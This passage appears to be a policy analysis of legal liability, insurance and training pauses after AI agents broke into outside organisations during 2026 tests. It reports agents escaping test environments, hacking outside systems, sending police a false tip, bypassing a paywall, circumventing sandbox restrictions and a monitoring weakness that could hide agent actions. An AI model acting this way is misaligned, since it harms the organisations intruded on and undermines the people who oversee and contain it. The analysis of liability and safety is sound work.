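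That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, because a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Meta and Google later made similar disclosures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026).

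More cases emerged in the autumn. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed in November, lists several from news reports. According to those reports, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government healthcare database, and another tried to get into a university library in New Mexico. Anthropic's Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though that figure doesn't show how many of them lost anything.

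### Why hacking law fits badly

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who knowingly enter a computer without permission. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to enter Hugging Face, and a court can't convict the agents.

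Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, in The Straits Times, quotes an article in which Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston made a similar point about liability. An employer generally has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if no manager ordered it, but the law does not yet treat an AI agent as an employee.

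Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to have such an accident could credibly claim ignorance, because everyone now knows that agents can break into computers. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company knew its agents were breaking into a particular computer, not just that they sometimes did such things. The appeals court in Viacom's case against YouTube treated a similar distinction as decisive, although it was interpreting copyright law.

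As a way round the problem, Mondaq suggests that a part of the Act that refers to recklessness might cover a company that switches off safeguards and leaves a test connected to the outside world. But that part still requires someone to have entered the computer intentionally, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. The Act also lets victims sue, but it excludes claims over negligently designed software, and OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers a claim about a badly contained model.

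Federal officials have not sounded eager to test these arguments. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau needed to go after people who build such models to commit crimes. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that by 13 October California's attorney general had begun an inquiry, but nobody had brought criminal charges. Two senators had proposed extending the Act to companies that operate AI agents.

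### What a victim could claim

Negligence is a more promising claim, because Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take a reasonable precaution and that this caused its losses, not that OpenAI wanted its agents to break in. The obvious precaution is a test environment with no route to the internet. OpenAI took a similar step in the autumn, when it barred internet access before resuming training. Hugging Face generally couldn't use that later change to prove negligence, so it would need experts to testify that a careful company would have cut off internet access in July.

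OpenAI could argue that nobody foresaw such an escape. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that later defendants will find that argument much harder to make. Law firms are already warning their clients, and Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking* calls the legal exposure from agents foreseeable.

One company's accident makes the next accident more expensive for every company, even if nobody sues over the first. This reverses the second-mover advantage, in which a company benefits by learning from a rival's lawsuit. As soon as OpenAI published what had happened, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had a legal reason to tighten their tests.

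Negligence law also covers purely financial losses poorly, because American courts often refuse to award damages for them in cases between strangers. If an agent copies files from a small company, the company's main loss is what it spends on investigators, and it may not be able to recover that money. The family of a patient who dies because an agent disabled a hospital's computers, by contrast, has an ordinary injury claim.

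Trespass law protects computers as property. But California's highest court decided in 2003 that an unwelcome electronic message is not a trespass unless it damages the computer system or interferes with how it works. An agent might meet that test if it slowed or broke Hugging Face's servers, but perhaps not if it only looked around. Trespass also normally requires an intentional act, so the victim would again have to say whose intention counts.

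Strict liability would avoid most of these difficulties. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage. But tort law generally makes the owner of a wild animal pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was locked. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says some people want the same rule for escaped agents, but he describes the law as largely unwritten.

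California no longer lets a company that develops an AI system escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits cite this rule in their lawsuit. The victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong.

No victim is publicly known to have sued or been paid. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that companies should be accountable for such mistakes, but that Hugging Face would not take legal action for now. Even if all the organisations that OpenAI contacted sued and won, the total damages might be modest. If 100 of them had each spent $1 million on investigation and repairs, OpenAI would owe $100 million, less than half the Florida verdict against Tesla.

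Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it wasn't thinking mainly about damages. Two of its three victims had not detected the intrusions, so telling them gave them the information they would need to sue. But keeping quiet would also have been risky, because OpenAI's case had made journalists and regulators look for similar ones.

### Whether lawsuits caused the pauses

The table sets the companies' main decisions in 2026 beside the legal steps.

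| Date | Incidents and company decisions | Legal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | – | Florida sues OpenAI over ChatGPT |
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 30–31 July | Anthropic discloses three intrusions | Hugging Face says it won't take legal action for now |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | – |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its own pause in some training | – |
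| About 20 September | After another incident, OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | – |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces the September pause | – |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Florida asks for a ban on new models without outside approval |
| 30 September | – | Federal Trade Commission confirms an investigation |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | – |
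| 14 October | – | The commission reportedly demands documents; eight states sue OpenAI |
| 12 November | – | Four nonprofits sue five AI developers |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the Hugging Face intrusion and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says that some training paused for two weeks and that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

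Hugging Face had said by then that it wouldn't sue for the moment. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, but pausing training would have done little to help in that case. But OpenAI's lawyers could presumably see, as Calo did, that a second intrusion would be much harder to defend than the first. Because a pause that prevents a second intrusion reduces both the danger and the legal risk, the two motives can't be told apart from the timing of events.

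Anthropic said in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It had disclosed its intrusions a month earlier, and nobody is known to have sued over them before the post.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, so it began around 20 September. OpenAI announced it on Friday 25 September, and Florida filed its motion the following Monday. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman described the pause "after Florida's filing". He did speak after the filing, but the pause had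 begun about a week before it.

OpenAI then restarted training three days after the motion, before the judge had ruled on it. A company acting mainly out of fear of that judge would probably have waited. OpenAI's explanation, that it had finished strengthening its defences, fits the dates better. It announced the restart only on 23 October, after eight more states had sued it. The delay may have been legally convenient, but the announcement also disclosed a flaw in widely used software, and companies often withhold such news until there is a fix.

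The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also seems to have come before Florida's motion. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* appeared the day Florida filed, so OpenAI must have run the tests earlier. In those tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI would also have known, however, how badly such results would look in court if the model later broke into an outside system.

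It is harder to tell when pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and Axios reported that it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). But Axios had also reported, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. If the companies already knew about the investigation then, they were under federal pressure before every pause in the table.

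Even so, the FTC seems unlikely to have caused the pauses. Its investigation concerned harm to consumers, and the demands about safety incidents came only after OpenAI had resumed training. For a first violation, the FTC usually gets an order telling the company to change its conduct, and can fine the company if it disobeys. An order requiring many years of outside audits could still burden a company more than a fine would. The European Union's AI Office has also asked both companies for information, though legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the intrusions.

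### Florida's September motion

The intrusions and the companies' accounts of them helped cause lawsuits, but the lawsuits played a smaller part in causing pauses. When Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought an emergency order to stop OpenAI's model development, he relied on the company's security disclosures and on chief executive Sam Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. In his brief, he called the order a rare injunction that the defendants "themselves have publicly endorsed", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). He also cited reports that the two companies' models were behind tens of thousands of security incidents, only a few of which the public had heard about, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*.

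Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. According to Perry, Uthmeier also wants the court to make OpenAI stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, stop misrepresenting its safety, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

These requests fit the June lawsuit better than the ban on new models does. In June, the Florida Attorney General asked for an order against OpenAI's practices in the State of Florida, and OpenAI can argue that a county judge there has little basis for supervising research in California. OpenAI also already has some outside review. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined its internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. But those evaluators could only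 report their findings, whereas Florida wants an outsider who can refuse approval.

OpenAI answered that it had already paused training and would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The pause weakened the case for an emergency order, since a judge has less reason to hurry if the risky work has stopped. That argument became much less persuasive on 1 October. The motion was still undecided in mid-November.

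### Releases during the slowdown

OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models during this period. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. The launch went ahead despite evidence that had helped to justify a pause in August, although the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

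The companies can defend pausing training while still selling their models, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test with reduced safeguards, and models on public sale have more restrictions. But training costs money and sales bring it in, so a company that wanted to look careful at little expense would do the same. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution because OpenAI gave up sales, though customers could still use the earlier Astra.

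Google and Meta said less about slowing down, and neither is known to have paused its training. On 30 September Google announced a new model, with access restricted at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns but implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

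Google and Meta were not the first to stop training, which suggests that greater wealth does not make a company more cautious. But they had disclosed far fewer intrusions than OpenAI, so they may have had less to fix.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, in San Francisco. The groups want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any AI system more capable than each company's best current model, according to Athrappully. They also want the companies to stop work on systems that improve themselves without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

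The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The law does not provide for damages, so the formula for expected liability has little bearing on this case.

A practice counts as unlawful under this law if it breaks some other law. The complaint names five such practices, Bot Mutiny reports:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
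- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits say these practices create a public nuisance and conflict with California's policies on safe AI development and computer security. They have much better evidence for the last two practices, because agents have already escaped and hacked outside computers. Their claims about the first three depend more on predictions.

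Even if the proposed ban worked, whichever company was ahead on the day of the order would stay ahead of the other four, because each would have to stay at the level of its own best model. Companies outside the lawsuit could keep improving their models and overtake all five.

The defendants will probably first dispute whether the nonprofits have the right to sue. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI* (2025) summarises an earlier case in which a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. The court held that he lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute, but let him rewrite four of his five claims.

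The California case may get past that obstacle. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided the association hadn't spent the resources on the lawsuit.

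The companies can also argue that elected politicians should decide how fast AI develops. OpenAI argued in the Hawaii case that AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. California judges can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and this case asks one judge to set a capability limit for five companies. The midterm elections had just given control of Congress to Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, so the companies can argue that lawmakers will soon address the issue.

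Against the nuisance claim, the companies can cite the safeguards they have added and the usefulness of their products, which courts weigh against the harm. They can also argue that an order covering all new models goes far beyond the intrusions the nonprofits can prove. A judge who found a nuisance could require secure test environments instead.

By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. California gives a defendant 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the companies may not have had to answer by early December.

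### Warnings as evidence

The nonprofits' complaint quotes the defendants' executives at length, because American courts let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. Amodei put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The complaint alleges that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

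Some of these quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. The complaint quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". A fuller version in Today Headline includes the words "sort of", and the man who brought the Hawaii lawsuit concedes in the same article that Altman was probably joking. Amodei's 25% figure was about the whole future of AI, and he gave a 75% chance that it would go well. Neither remark shows that anything the companies do now is a nuisance.

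Plaintiffs were already citing AI companies' warnings before the intrusions. In June 2023, a proposed class action quoted Altman's remark and asked a court to freeze the development of OpenAI's products, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. OpenAI has released many models since. After the 2026 intrusions, plaintiffs can also point to agents that escaped and did damage, and argue that the companies had predicted this kind of trouble and carried on.

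An earlier warning can help a victim prove that harm was foreseeable, as negligence requires. It can also raise the award, because a jury may punish a company that consciously ignored a danger. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to publish a test in which an agent escaped. If she publishes it, and a similar agent later disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the family's lawyer will show her post to the jury. Keeping the test secret would prevent the hospital and rival companies from learning from it, and a lawyer may still find it in the company's emails, which would look much worse to a jury than a public post.

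The law of evidence makes the choice a little harder. Many negligence trials exclude evidence of safety improvements made after an accident, which can help a company that changes its practices. The rule does not cover what the company said before the accident or what it says afterwards about the cause. In August OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. If its agents cause serious harm next year, the victims will quote that post as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk.

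A company can also get into legal trouble for staying silent about risks. In June Florida accused OpenAI of concealing serious risks, and in September it quoted Altman's public warnings. The two accusations are compatible if OpenAI told customers that ChatGPT was safe while telling politicians that AI might be catastrophic. A company that gave both groups the same warning would be harder to accuse of deception, though perhaps easier to accuse of recklessness. Companies selling shares to the public also have to describe their main risks, and the nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

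Meta's experience suggests that saying less about AI's dangers offers a company limited protection. The complaint quotes a mild statement from Zuckerberg, who acknowledged "many important concerns" about superhuman AI and the need to keep humanity in control. Meta still faces the same proposed ban as the companies whose leaders spoke of the end of the world. When several companies build similar systems, one company's warnings help show that the danger was foreseeable to all of them.

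Executives who want everyone to slow down also have to consider antitrust law. One company can pause whenever it likes, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may be illegal. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of making such an agreement. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused to let the SpaceX division separate itself from what appears to be the same case. By mid-November, Google was also a defendant in a separate lawsuit for racing ahead.

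## Insurance cover and Anthropic's share prospectus

Most companies deal with the risk of lawsuits partly by buying liability insurance, which pays damages up to an agreed limit. AI developers can buy very little of it. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover for AI risks in late 2025, and in October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The shortage of insurance left more of both companies' own money at risk, but they kept releasing models.

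### How insurers price risk

An insurer sets its price mainly from past claims. If one in a hundred similar firms each year owes $1 million, the insurer expects to pay an average of $10,000 per firm and charges somewhat more to cover its costs and profit.

Insurance can make a company careless, because the insurer pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard, and Trout lists the ways insurers limit it. They can make the company pay the first part of any loss, inspect its operations, charge safer companies less, and refuse to cover a company that won't take certain precautions. They can also reject a claim if the company broke the policy's terms.

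Whether insurance makes people safer depends on how much the insurer knows about the risks. Suppose a maker of warehouse robots pays $10 million a year for full cover, and an emergency brake that would prevent many injuries costs $2 million a year. If the insurer cuts the premium to $6 million for robots with the brake, the maker fits it. If the insurer can't tell which robots are safer and charges $10 million regardless, the maker saves money by leaving the brake off.

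### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers know little about AI, which Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* attributes to fast-changing technology and a short history of losses. By the time an insurer has collected three years of claims about one model, the developer will have replaced it several times. Zurich North America complained that companies can't always identify everything their employees use AI for, according to a CNBC report relayed in Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*.

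A bigger problem is that one faulty model can harm many of an insurer's customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will usually fall between $8 million and $12 million, so $15 million in premiums comfortably covers it. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it leads to a $100,000 claim against every one of them. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one.

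Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He was more worried about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", such as a flaw in a popular model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

### Exclusions and specialist policies

In late 2025 three large American insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, AI Central reported. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately but wanted the option to do so later.

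Standard wording then made it easier for other insurers to follow. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes policy language for much of the American market, published new exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms that insurers can attach to a general liability policy.

| Form | What it excludes if the claim arises from generative AI | Example of an excluded claim |
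|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A chatbot miscalculates a load and a scaffold falls on a passer-by |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or finished work | An AI-designed heater burns its owner |

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance and so benefits if customers worry about gaps in their cover. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so the count doesn't show how many policies contain one. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler that he didn't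 know how many insurers were adopting them. Competition may discourage some insurers from doing so, because a policy with a broad AI exclusion is harder to sell.

Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. Older policies covered some losses from hacking because nobody had thought to exclude them, which insurers call "silent" cover. Insurers then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies, and the National Law Review expects AI insurance to follow the same path. But Rosanes points out that businesses could already buy separate cyber cover when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard policies. The AI exclusions came into force before any state-licensed insurer sold a replacement under the state's usual rules, known as an "admitted" policy.

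Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury, so they don't fill the gap in cover, according to Digi24. If the builder in the table has form CG 40 47 on its general policy, neither that policy nor a typical cyber policy would pay the injured passer-by.

Start-ups have begun to sell specialist cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard (Fortune, 2025). The chief executive of another start-up, Testudo, told S&P Global that it wanted to begin underwriting early in the market's development. Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model produces an answer, so a black-box exclusion could remove most of the cover.

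These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they can also raise a developer's costs. A hospital that can't insure an AI agent may refuse to buy it, or may ask the developer to indemnify it against injury claims its insurer won't cover.

### What cover the developers have

The best information about OpenAI's cover comes from a Financial Times report of October 2025, which Insurance Journal summarised. People familiar with OpenAI's policy said it covered up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another person said the figure was much lower. All of them agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the lawsuits against it. A $300 million policy would pay for one verdict the size of the $243 million verdict against Tesla, with $57 million left over.

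OpenAI also considered setting aside investors' money for claims, and discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that it would own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-era risks, according to Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. A captive can organise a company's savings and buy cover from other insurers, but without that cover the company still bears all the risk. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and a jury awarded $3 billion, OpenAI would still have to find the other $2 billion.

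The amount of Anthropic's insurance cover is not public. The company paid part of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, so insurance evidently did not cover the whole sum.

If Shavell is right, having to pay damages themselves should make rich AI companies more careful, at least about accidents they could afford to pay for. But no developer is publicly known to have delayed a model because an insurer refused to cover it.

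### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, the first step in selling its shares to the public. According to the National Law Review, the company wrote that its insurance might not cover liability for its models, whether the harm came from misuse, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. It also said it might be unable to buy some AI cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". Anthropic doubted that any single insurer, or "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", had enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

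Anthropic warned that models had been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", Bloomberg Law reports. It also said that some capabilities might be discovered only after a release, which could force it to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Releasing a model too early could therefore be expensive even if nobody sued.

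What Anthropic wrote about insurance fits what Kalinich had said a year earlier, so it is probably an accurate description of the market. It is much weaker evidence of why Anthropic releases a model or holds one back, because companies have a legal reason to put every serious risk in a prospectus, the document that describes the shares to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement omitted an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Adding a paragraph about a remote danger costs almost nothing, but omitting it could cost billions if the danger becomes real and the share price collapses. Fear of lawsuits clearly shapes the list of risks, but those lawsuits would come from shareholders rather than from people a model might injure.

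Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's list includes harm to the public only where it might become a cost to the company. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

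The list of risks was still unusually long. It filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages when SpaceX went public in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX also has an AI division, so owning an AI developer doesn't alone explain the length. Anthropic's founders have always talked about danger more than most of their rivals, and their lawyers may have thought it unwise to tell investors less than the founders had told the public.

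Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal company. He also found that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic treats pacing AI development as something the whole industry must do together. He found that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate its own research. On this reading, competition limits how long Anthropic would wait.

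Anthropic's chief executive sounded firmer once the shares were trading. Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so shareholders can't easily remove them for delaying a product. That makes the promise easier to keep, but the same control would also let the founders release a product early.

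### Whether Anthropic could pay

Anthropic's finances are a better guide to its exposure than the list of risks. The figures below come from the filing it amended on 2 November, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026 | $131.8 billion |
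| Revenue, January to September | $33.2 billion |
| Net loss, January to September | $104 billion |
| Commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing | $895.4 billion |
| Part of those commitments due within 12 months | $69.8 billion |

Most of the loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, it had to record the notes as a larger debt. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

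Anthropic could therefore pay far more than it could a year earlier. In 2025, Trout was unsure whether the company could meet a $20 billion liability. By September 2026, it held $131.8 billion. Suppose its models had a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm for which courts would hold it liable. If Anthropic had only the $13 billion it raised in September 2025, its expected payout would be $130 million a year. With $131.8 billion, it could pay the full $100 billion, so its expected payout would be $1 billion a year.

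If Shavell's formula were the main influence, such an increase should have made Anthropic noticeably more reluctant to release models. Anthropic paused some training in August 2026 but launched new models in September. The formula may exaggerate the change, partly because investors already valued the company at $183 billion in 2025, and its owners would have lost that value in a disaster too.

Anthropic's spending commitments could reduce what victims recover. After paying the $69.8 billion due within a year, Anthropic would have $62 billion left from its September cash, plus whatever its business and new investors brought in. If a disaster drove away customers, Anthropic would also owe money to suppliers. In a bankruptcy, victims would generally have to share what remained with other creditors who hold no collateral. If victims were owed $100 billion, suppliers claimed $300 billion for broken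 contracts, and $200 billion remained, both groups would get 50 cents on the dollar.

Those commitments are also better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its warnings are. It promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing while expecting that it might have to bear the cost of a catastrophe without insurance. It may have spent more on safeguards because it was uninsured, but it still planned to grow.

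### How investors responded

On 10 November Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Two days later, the four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic and its rivals from developing more capable models. Anthropic then sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, a record for a first public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which valued the company at around $2 trillion including employees' share rights, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

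Anthropic needs better models to justify its valuation, so the share price should have fallen if investors had expected the lawsuit to succeed. Other news may have pushed the price up at the same time, but the suit was not a serious obstacle.

Investors may also have believed the warnings about catastrophe and bought anyway. A shareholder who puts in $10,000 can't lose more than $10,000, no matter how much harm the company does. To that investor, a 1% yearly chance of ruin is a small drawback in a share that rose by a third before its first trade. Shavell's judgment-proof problem applies to shareholders as well as to poor companies, which is one reason to doubt that the stock market will make AI developers careful about the worst accidents.

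### The case for compulsory insurance

A government could require AI developers to buy insurance for catastrophes, much as Texas required of its oil drillers. Trout supports such a requirement, which might benefit AIUC, though he says the company did not fund his research.

Such a requirement would make the start-up in the earlier example behave like its richer rival. The $100 million premium for full cover is twice the $50 million a year the product would earn, so the start-up would not release the product without changes. With the $10 million safety programme, the premium would fall to $25 million, and the start-up could release the product and keep $15 million.

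Trout thinks a badly designed requirement could do harm, and he attaches several conditions:

- The insurance should cover catastrophes, especially those that injure people who never bought the product. Customers already punish companies for ordinary faults by going elsewhere.
- A single specialised insurer should cover the few leading developers. Competing insurers might underprice the risk to win business.
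- That insurer should ideally be a mutual, which means that the developers would own it together.
- The law should not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive that insures only its owner.
- Liability rules should make clear in advance who pays, preferably without victims having to prove fault.

A mutual insurer would give AI companies, which distrust one another's safety work, a reason to insist on inspections before an accident. If OpenAI's agents caused a $10 billion accident, for example, Anthropic and Google would help pay for it. The mutual could also fund safety research that no single company wants to pay for because its rivals would benefit.

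But the owners of a mutual could also use it to keep out competitors. If a new developer needs cover to operate, and its rivals decide whether it gets any, those rivals could set conditions that only a large company can meet. A regulator would have to supervise admissions and prices, which would remove some of the advantage of leaving the job to a private insurer.

Critics also doubt that insurers could price the risk. Suppose the insurer can't tell whether the start-up's safety programme works, so it charges every developer $40 million. The start-up would keep $10 million without the programme and nothing with it, so it would skip the programme and release the more dangerous product. Trout's paper includes case studies of how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. The terrorism case is not entirely reassuring, because American insurers widely excluded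 terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress had to agree to share the losses.

Even insurers with the power to inspect may do it badly. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risk to gain customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. If lawmakers relied on such an insurer and put off writing their own safety rules, compulsory insurance could leave the public less protected.

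Finally, a law can't create money that insurers don't have. Five developers could each put $10 billion into a mutual insurer, and Anthropic's cash suggests that the largest could afford it. That $50 billion would cover a severe accident but not the catastrophe Anthropic described to investors. The rest would have to come from the developers' remaining assets or from the government, which covers the excess for nuclear accidents in some countries.

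## Nuclear power and vaccines: large suppliers that asked for a liability limit

In the 1950s American reactor companies faced the same shortage of insurance that AI developers face now. Insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from the worst accident engineers could imagine. The companies told Congress they would not run reactors without protection, and in 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised to pay most of it. Vaccine makers won protection from lawsuits in 1976 and again in 1986.

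Shavell's argument implies that large companies will want a liability limit most, since a small firm has few assets to lose. AI companies have begun to ask lawmakers for protection too, so it matters whether the nuclear and vaccine companies would have stayed out of the market without it.

### What the reactor companies told Congress

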